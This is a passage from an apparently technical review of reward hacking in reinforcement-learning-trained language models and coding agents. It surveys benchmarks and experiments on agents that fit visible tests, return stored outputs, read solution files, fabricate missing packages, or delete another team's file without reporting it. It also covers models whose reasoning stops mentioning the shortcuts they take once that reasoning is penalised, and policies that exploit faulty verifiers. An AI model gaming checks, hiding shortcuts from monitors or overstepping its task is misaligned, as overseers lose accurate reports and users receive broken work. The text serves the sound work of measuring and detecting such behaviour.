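| 16 | 74.0% | 50.8% |
| 128 | 99.7% | 56.0% |

The trained model does much better when given one attempt but falls behind when given four or more. It can still solve the hard problem, but only about once in a thousand tries.

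Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in published models. They gave each base model and its trained version the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps models find solutions they could already reach more efficiently, but doesn't give them new reasoning abilities.

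A model given many attempts might guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning on grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The two models' scores also crossed on programming tests as the number of attempts grew, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

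Hochlehnert and colleagues say they found no consistent loss of diversity, but they tested only up to k = 10, and their figures fit the earlier part of Yue's curves. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10. On AMC 2023, a lead of 6.1 points became a deficit of 1.7 over the same range.

### Longer training and checked reasoning

One reply is that the training runs were too short. *The Hidden Costs* describes ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Its developers report solutions that did not appear in samples from the base model, and say the gains were largest where the base model had struggled. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) presents this result as the main counterclaim to Yue's conclusion.

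Another reply is that pass@k should also check the reasoning. CoT-pass@k counts a success only if the answer is correct and the written reasoning is valid, and it often shows larger gains from training than pass@k does. If the base model reaches many of its correct answers through bad reasoning, ordinary pass@k overstates its ability. Yue's manual checks suggest that this was rare on grade-school problems, but they covered only a few dozen problems. Checking reasoning on a larger scale usually requires another model as judge, which can make the errors discussed earlier.

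*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that overall pass@256 can fall while a model learns to solve new problems, because training too long on problems it already solves makes its answers less varied. The researchers selected problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and a noticeable share became solvable during training.

Selecting problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts can create an apparent gain without any training. If the model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. The appropriate control is therefore a new set of 256 attempts by the base model. The paper's other experiment avoids this difficulty by testing on the full benchmarks. When the researchers updated the model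 only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the limit to the choice of training problems. The policy learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it needs outside structure, such as a graded sequence of tasks, to learn from the hardest ones.

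Other evidence from 2026 favours Yue's view. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a small Qwen model solved 29 grade-school problems after training that it had previously got wrong. The base model solved 60% of them within four attempts and all of them within 64. These were easy problems, though, and the base model's success rate on them was already 23.5% with a single sampled answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the disagreement to how well the base model fits the task, and notes that longer training can make rare solutions more common.

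Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the base model could in principle produce almost any solution given enough attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, the model has learned something useful in practice, even though the base model could already have produced that solution.

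### Pass@k and overoptimisation

Whether a falling pass@k means overoptimisation depends on the true objective. For a user who asks once and relies on the answer, the trained model in the two-problem example is better, and more training may improve it further. The same training makes the model worse for a team that generates 128 candidate proofs and checks them all with a program. Their reference score is pass@128, which falls while the proxy reward, average single-answer accuracy, keeps rising.

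The two curves can cross even with a perfect answer key, because training can concentrate on common solutions at the expense of rare ones. A crossing therefore doesn't show that the policy exploited the verifier. A trained model that stays ahead at every k may still do so because the verifier accepts some of its wrong answers.

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers inflates pass@k more when k is large. If each attempt at an unsolvable problem has a 1% chance of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, pass@128 for that problem is 72%.

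## Hidden tests and planted shortcuts for coding agents

A wrong program can pass a test suite every time if it fits the tests instead of the task. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and read the results, often for hours. It can run the tests after every change, so it has many opportunities to write such a program. Developers often rely on the final pass rate because they don't have time to read all the code.

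Researchers can compare a coding agent's pass rate on the tests it has seen with its pass rate on tests it has never seen. They can also plant a shortcut in the task and record how often agents take it.

### Visible and hidden tests of the same program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two test suites, one visible (59 tests on average) and one hidden (93 on average).

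The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

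One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. This is a proxy-reference gap in which the visible pass rate is the proxy reward. The hidden tests are harder, so the two percentages are not quite on the same scale.

Zhao and colleagues used an outer program that repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code, without training any models. Two of the three search methods favoured the version with the highest visible score, much as best-of-n selection does. All models reached nearly the maximum visible score on average. With Claude Code as the agent, the gap was still 43 to 48 points under all three methods.

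In one search for a C compiler, selection on visible tests discarded the better program. The agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead kept a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it compiled nothing and only returned stored outputs for the visible test programs. Training on the visible tests would also have reinforced that version.

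### Program size and length of search

The largest gaps grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Program size may also be a proxy for sparse test coverage, because the visible test suites hardly grow with the programs. Tasks under 10,000 lines have about one visible test per 100 lines, and those over 25,000 lines have about one per 840. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the connections between features grow in number much faster than the tests do. Varying the number of tests on one task would show how much test coverage matters.

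The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for two of the three agents it rose in the later steps. An earlier version of the work found a clearer trend on 43 tasks of speeding up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score measured the kernel by itself, and the private score measured the training speed of a full model that used it. The share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

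The researchers counted every public gain without a private gain as reward hacking, but some of those gains may be real improvements that were too small to detect. If a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall, which measurement noise can easily hide.

### Lack of skill or gaming?

Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench. Their visible scores were about the same as weaker models', but their hidden scores were higher. A large gap may therefore mean only that the agent could not write a program good enough for the harder tests.

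Such a gap can be large even without gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of new situations, independently of the others. The program then passes 95% of tests that use one feature, 81% of tests that combine four, and 60% of tests that combine ten. Compared with single-feature tests, the gap is 14 points for four features and 35 points for ten.

Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but did not share information, or the program mishandled unusual cases. These failures still count as reward hacking, but they do not show that the agent tried to exploit the tests. A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the hidden pass rate has to be reported with the gap.

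A compiler from outside the experiment provides a rough control. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had optimised it against the visible tests, so fitting them cannot explain this 14.5-point gap. Almost all its failures were on tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs, which is a separate requirement rather than a combination of visible features. The agents' median gap on the same task was 55 points. The difference of about 40 points is not a clean estimate of gaming, because half of the hidden tests came from the suite used to develop the outside compiler.

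New tests of single features would better distinguish the explanations. A program that stores the expected outputs would fail them, while one whose features work separately but not together would pass them and fail only the tests of combinations. The drop in score from the visible tests to new tests of the same kind measures how closely the program fits the visible ones. Any further drop on the hidden tests reflects the difficulty of combining features.

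Researchers can also show the agent some combination tests. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had the skill but had no test to prompt it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. The hidden pass rate is again the safer measure, because harder visible tests can shrink the gap just by lowering the visible score.

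A third check is to withhold the tests from the agents. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding models series of 20 requests on real software projects and graded each request with tests the agents never saw. Depending on the model, 16% to 34% of the requests failed, and none of these failures can come from fitting the grading tests. The agents usually submitted the failed work because it passed tests they had written themselves. When asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right 53% of the time. Running SpecBench without its visible tests would give a similar baseline failure rate for each task.

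Hidden tests may also detect reward hacking less reliably than reading the code does. Zhao and colleagues report that on EvilGenie, an earlier benchmark, language-model judges detected it better than held-out tests did.

### Planted shortcuts

If researchers plant a shortcut, they can record its use directly instead of inferring it from a score. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. In some games, the file system contained a file with the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the agent could find files that let it read or influence the opponent's instructions. A fixed rule flags any use of these shortcuts, so researchers can count the uses without a judge.

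The hack rate is the share of game series in which the agent took at least one shortcut, so it rises with the length of the series. An agent that takes a shortcut in 10% of games, independently each time, has a hack rate of 10% in single games but 27% in series of three. Roth and colleagues also report how often agents won the games in which they took no shortcut. That figure may overstate how well agents play without shortcuts, because those games may be the easier ones.

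Across 12 models, the hack rate averaged 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also depended heavily on the type of shortcut. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the solution file in only 10%. OpenAI's o3 never read the instructions but opened the solution file in 29.1% of series. A test with only one of these shortcuts would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which shortcut it included.

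Roth and colleagues then made three games harder without changing the shortcuts, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game. Most models took shortcuts more often as the difficulty rose. Lack of skill and gaming can therefore occur together, because a model that struggles with the honest solution is more likely to look for a shortcut. Both could contribute to the larger gaps that weaker models show in SpecBench.

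Explicitly forbidding shortcuts made models take them less often but did not eliminate them. Once a model had taken a shortcut in a series, it almost always did so again.

Examples from other agents have a similar effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Shortcut rates are therefore comparable only if the agents start with similar histories.

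### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Using a planted shortcut is not always clearly cheating, because an agent that opens a file in its own workspace may not be breaking any rule. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this ambiguity with tests that no program can pass while following the specification. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench as a measure of whether a model will fabricate a solution when none exists.

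An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the pass rate on these tasks is the rate of cheating. Failures don't count as cheating, so lack of skill cannot inflate the rate, and the main objection to SpecBench doesn't apply. A low rate may still mean that the agent couldn't find an exploit. Impossible tasks also cannot show how often an agent takes a shortcut when an honest solution is available.

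*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) applied the same logic to agents that install software. The projects needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, so the tests could pass only if an agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. The agents fabricated a replacement in all 16 runs without a rule against this, and in 15 of the 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt.

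Two models cheated in none of 16 runs in a simpler agent program with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. This is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 17%, but it suggests that some shortcut rates partly measure whether the agent has an acceptable way to give up.

### Shortcuts hidden in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) combines a planted shortcut with a held-out score. Seven agents built prediction models for artificial datasets and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final models on a held-out set where the shortcut no longer worked.

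In one of the three tasks, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device. About 40% of the variance in the target comes from the row's features, 40% from an offset specific to the entity, and 20% from noise. An honest model, which uses only the features, can explain up to 40% of the variance on either test set. The public set contains the same entities as the training data, which has four rows for each. Predicting a new row's target by averaging the entity's four training targets explains about 75% of the variance, because the only errors are the noise in the new row and a quarter as much noise in the average. This shortcut explains none of the variance in the held-out set, which has only new entities.

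Two language models judged the runs and gave a verdict of reward hacking 57.1% of the time. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on a task with near-duplicate rows, and 16.3% on a task with random labels.

Some of these runs may have an innocent explanation. Using a customer's history is good practice if the model will serve the same customers, and the basic prompt asked only for the best score. However, the half of the runs whose prompt explicitly warned against exploiting overlapping entities and duplicates still had a rate of 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

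The judges' verdicts closely matched the scores. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, error on the held-out set exceeded error on the public set by a median of 1.005 in runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. This is weak evidence that the judges were right, because they saw the held-out scores and could, under their instructions, treat the gap itself as reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues call the comparison a coherence check, not independent validation. A stronger test would hide the held-out scores from the judges. When people labelled 25 cases, mostly chosen for difficulty, each judge agreed with the human labels on 19.

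The lowest rate in the experiment, 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, is also misleading because the agent logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Its rate was 46.8% among the runs with at least one experiment, so inactivity accounts for much of the low overall rate.

Each model had run in its own agent software, which could have caused some of the differences between models, so Prasad and colleagues ran two of them in the same program, OpenCode. The rate rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (95% interval −3.8 to +13.2) and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−11.4 to +3.3). The software had no consistent effect, but an effect of 10 points in either model remains possible.

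### Two models from the same base

All these experiments tested finished models, so they can't show whether post-training made shortcuts more common. Thaman's benchmark comes closer by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. The agents processed data, analysed logs, sped up programs and reconstructed files. Rule-based checks searched each run's records for shortcuts such as reading the grader's files, altering the scoring or skipping required steps.

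V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was at least 11.7 points higher in each of the four kinds of task. Smaller differences in the paper deserve less weight. Each model attempted ten instances of each kind of task, with six steps per instance, so a single shortcut would be more than 1% of the attempts at that kind of task. V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for individual kinds of task therefore can't be simple shares of those attempts.

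Thaman also reviewed 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed shortcuts. With a sample this small, the rules could still have missed shortcuts in almost 6% of unflagged runs, about ten times V3's measured rate. This is another reason why rates near zero are uncertain.

The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it lacks the supervised fine-tuning that was the focus of V3's post-training. Such fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and conventions, and its absence could by itself make shortcuts more common. The description of V3 also doesn't rule out some reinforcement learning. Thaman acknowledges that the models differ in their whole post-training and calls the comparison observational. A proper control would compare one fine-tuned checkpoint with copies of it after reinforcement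 learning, using several training seeds.

The difference is in the same direction for models from other companies, with rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, but those models differ in even more ways. Adding stricter checks and restricting file access in the environment cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Harder versions of the tasks raised the rate in all 13 models, including the two Claude models that had taken no shortcuts on the standard versions.

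### Shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a shortcut. In Thaman's experiment, models with readable reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the shortcuts they took. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

Training can make this blind spot larger. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

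| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often the model wrote about shortcuts, not in how often it took them. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. The number mentioned in its reasoning would then fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% improvement.

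In a comparable control run, Google no longer let the penalty take the reasoning into account, and wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the silence about shortcuts. Evaluators should therefore count shortcuts from the agent's actions and results, at least when training has put pressure on the reasoning.

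### Current shortcut rates

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes the design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

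| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the two OpenAI models is negligible, since a 7.5-point difference in just one of the 25 scenarios would shift the average by 0.3 points. The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to come from one scenario.

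Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

These differences in definition and task make rates from separate benchmarks hard to compare. Four somewhat older models were tested on both the text games and the data tasks.

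| Model | Text games (Roth and colleagues) | Data tasks (Prasad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took shortcuts about half as often as Kimi K2.5 in the games, but more than three times as often on the data tasks. The order still reverses when Kimi's inactive runs are excluded. A team that wants to know whether its own training encouraged shortcuts therefore has to run the same benchmark, with the same agent software and prompts, on the model before and after training.

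## Faulty checkers compared with an exact one during training

The hidden tests, judge panels and human raters in the earlier experiments all make mistakes, so part of any gap between proxy reward and reference score may come from errors in the reference. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem by using a task whose correct answers a program can compute. They trained the same policy against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. The design resembles the one with a gold reward model, but the reference is a program instead of another learned model.

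### Computing every correct reason

The task is to explain access-control decisions. A set of rules, called the gate, allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute every decision.

The program can therefore determine exactly which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

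The policy sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A second program extracts the features that the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

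with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose a gate blocks a request because an intern without authentication is sending data to a public website, and these three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites exactly these three scores 1. One that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.8. One that cites eight features, including these three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

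### Padding and silence

The starting policy, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scored 0.731 on 96 requests from four gates that training never used. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning with the exact reward, it scored 0.838 with one seed and 0.905 with another, a mean of 0.871. These control runs show that the policy could learn the task.

One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. Adding irrelevant features cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so an explanation that lists nearly every feature receives a full score. On the held-out requests, this verifier's score was 0.940 at the end of training, while the exact score had fallen to 0.667. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and from 5.1 to 8.6 with a second seed. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so monitoring length would have missed the padding.

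Another verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Because the prompt already contained the decision, almost every answer earned full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, the policy learned nothing because all the answers in the group had the same reward. The final exact score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score, so the perfect training reward reflected neither improvement nor exploitation.

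### Selection error

To predict such outcomes, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. Measuring it doesn't require a policy, so a team can do it before training.

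In the table, two values in a cell come from two seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Steps without a learning signal | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |
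| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only sufficiency | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |

Selection error separated harmless verifiers from harmful ones. Training with any verifier whose selection error was below 0.1 gave a result at most 0.065 below the exact-reward mean, while every verifier with selection error above 0.19 led to a shortfall of at least 0.158. Among the harmful verifiers, selection error did not predict the size of the shortfall. The decision-only verifier had the highest selection error in that group but the smallest shortfall.

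Selection error alone also doesn't show how a run will go wrong. Random misreading at 15% and the recall-only verifier have nearly the same selection error, but only the recall-only verifier led to padding. To distinguish them, Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded whether a verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Optimistic verifiers with a high selection error led to padding, unless their rewards were so uniform that learning stopped. A short pilot run can reveal whether rewards are that uniform.

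The size of the proxy-reference gap was a poor guide to how well the policy learned. At the end of training, the verifier with a missing rule scored answers more than 0.3 below their exact value, yet the policy learned almost as well as with the exact reward. The verifier still ranked the answers almost correctly, and ranking is mostly what matters in GRPO-style training.

Arunkumar and colleagues also report that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error. This figure depends on multiplying selection error by the share of steps that had a learning signal. With selection error alone, the same data give a slope of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so the evidence that optimism is worse in itself is weak.

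The researchers calculated the selection errors in the table after the first runs had finished, so these errors are also not true forecasts. An earlier audit on a single gate had ranked the verifiers similarly. The test explanations in both audits included padded ones, and padding was the exploit that the policies later found. An audit without padded text would have given the sufficiency verifier a much better result.

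### What a second implementation reproduced

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training program for different software and hardware and tested eight more configurations, including a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered the final exact score relative to its control in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policies again cited more features.

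The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Changes to the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. Starting from a better policy raised the damage for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087, perhaps because a weak policy cannot carry out the exploit well.

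The outcome-only verifier was also less predictable than the original run suggested. Its policy lost 0.019 relative to the control with one seed and 0.094 with another, about as much as with the sufficiency verifier. A policy that receives almost no learning signal can still drift, and the drift doesn't show in its reward, which stays at 1.

### Error rates and J

Many studies describe a verifier by its error rates instead of its ranking. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in one number:

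J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these rates are 20% and 10%, J is 0.7.

J is also the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. Here correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the overall average is 0.375. Subtracting it, as GRPO does, leaves +0.525 for correct answers and −0.175 for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give +0.75 and −0.25, so the errors have reduced the signal to 70% of its full strength. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation then rescales both.)

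In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Errors that leave J positive only slow learning. In their experiments with random errors on Python problems, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as the model predicted.

Even when errors are random, J does not fully describe them. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, accuracy in these experiments reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. In another study they review, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4.

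### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose that a verifier accepts every answer containing Python code and judges the rest correctly, and that the policy writes code in 10% of its answers. Answers with code are correct 10% of the time, and the others 40% of the time. The verifier makes no false negatives and accepts 14% of wrong answers, so J starts at 0.86. But answers with code always earn 1, while the others earn 0.4 on average, so training favours code. Once every answer contains code, accuracy has fallen from 37% to 10%, and J has dropped to 0 without ever being negative.

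Correct answers earned more reward on average than wrong ones, but averaging over all wrong answers hides a problem. Answers written in the style that earned the most reward were usually wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building them into an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, then measured single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

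| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

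Accepting a random half of all wrong answers did little harm, but accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policies wrote something resembling code and made up its output, instead of just adding the word to good solutions. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy only levelled off, because the word fitted easily in front of ordinary reasoning.

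The runs that levelled off may have improved the models less than it appears. Qwen's accuracy before training was 20.6% at the usual sampling temperature but 53.3% at a lower one, so much of the rise to 64.3% could come from less random sampling.

In a further 51 runs, Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases as triggers. The result depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both tended to appear in somewhat worse answers. Final accuracy was 2% with "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and 89% with "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%.

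Whether a verifier ruins training can depend on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally with the verifier that had ruined training for the other two models.

Lowering a verifier's false-positive rate can also reduce the trained policy's accuracy. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, passed fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both. The one-sided verifiers still led to lower accuracy than the two-sided one, probably because they trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

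False negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Using the exact verifier in one step out of ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step.

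No one can detect such errors from the training log alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's rewards, so both cases produce the same distribution of logs, and any alarm based only on the logs would go off equally often in both. A person who reads the answers can do better by using knowledge about correctness that the verifier's rewards don't contain.

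### Leaky tests with little measured harm

Injected errors are easy to study, but they may be easier to exploit than the errors in ordinary test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two existing suites in a preregistered experiment. Preregistration means recording the predictions, measures and thresholds before the relevant data exist, so that researchers cannot choose them to fit the results.

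Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group had five seeds, and everything else was the same.

The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 held-out tasks, they scored 0.20 points lower than the other group (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). The upper limit on the loss, 0.75 points, was well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

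Most of the extra reward probably came from the easier tests rather than from anything the policy learned. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was about as high in the first steps as later. Wrong and correct programs for the same task usually earned the same reward, so training did not favour the wrong ones. But in 11.9% of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger suite.

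The result does not show that leaky tests are harmless, because the 1.5-point margin was generous compared with the gain from training. Training improved held-out accuracy by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

Zhang also audited the tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task, then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs wrongly rewarded during training. The audit predicted where false positives would occur, but this does not mean it predicted the damage they would do.

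The larger suite also made errors. Under written rules, only 47.6% of the 2,821 supposedly wrong programs were actually wrong. In other cases, the suite itself was wrong, for example because its tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The estimate was 68.8% before Zhang refined the rules.

Preregistration made it easier to judge a finding from an analysis that Zhang planned after seeing the data. The runs with the original tests did 1.6 points worse on held-out tasks with leaky tests, but a second model family showed a 1.4-point difference in the opposite direction. Zhang labels the finding exploratory and also reports that two checks of the rules for labelling wrong programs failed before the main analysis.

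### True and proxy reward in the same log

Zhang's policies could exploit the tests only by writing a program whose faults the tests missed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model access to the test. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test.

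The proxy reward is 1 if the edited test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as reward hacking, so no judge has to interpret the model's behaviour.

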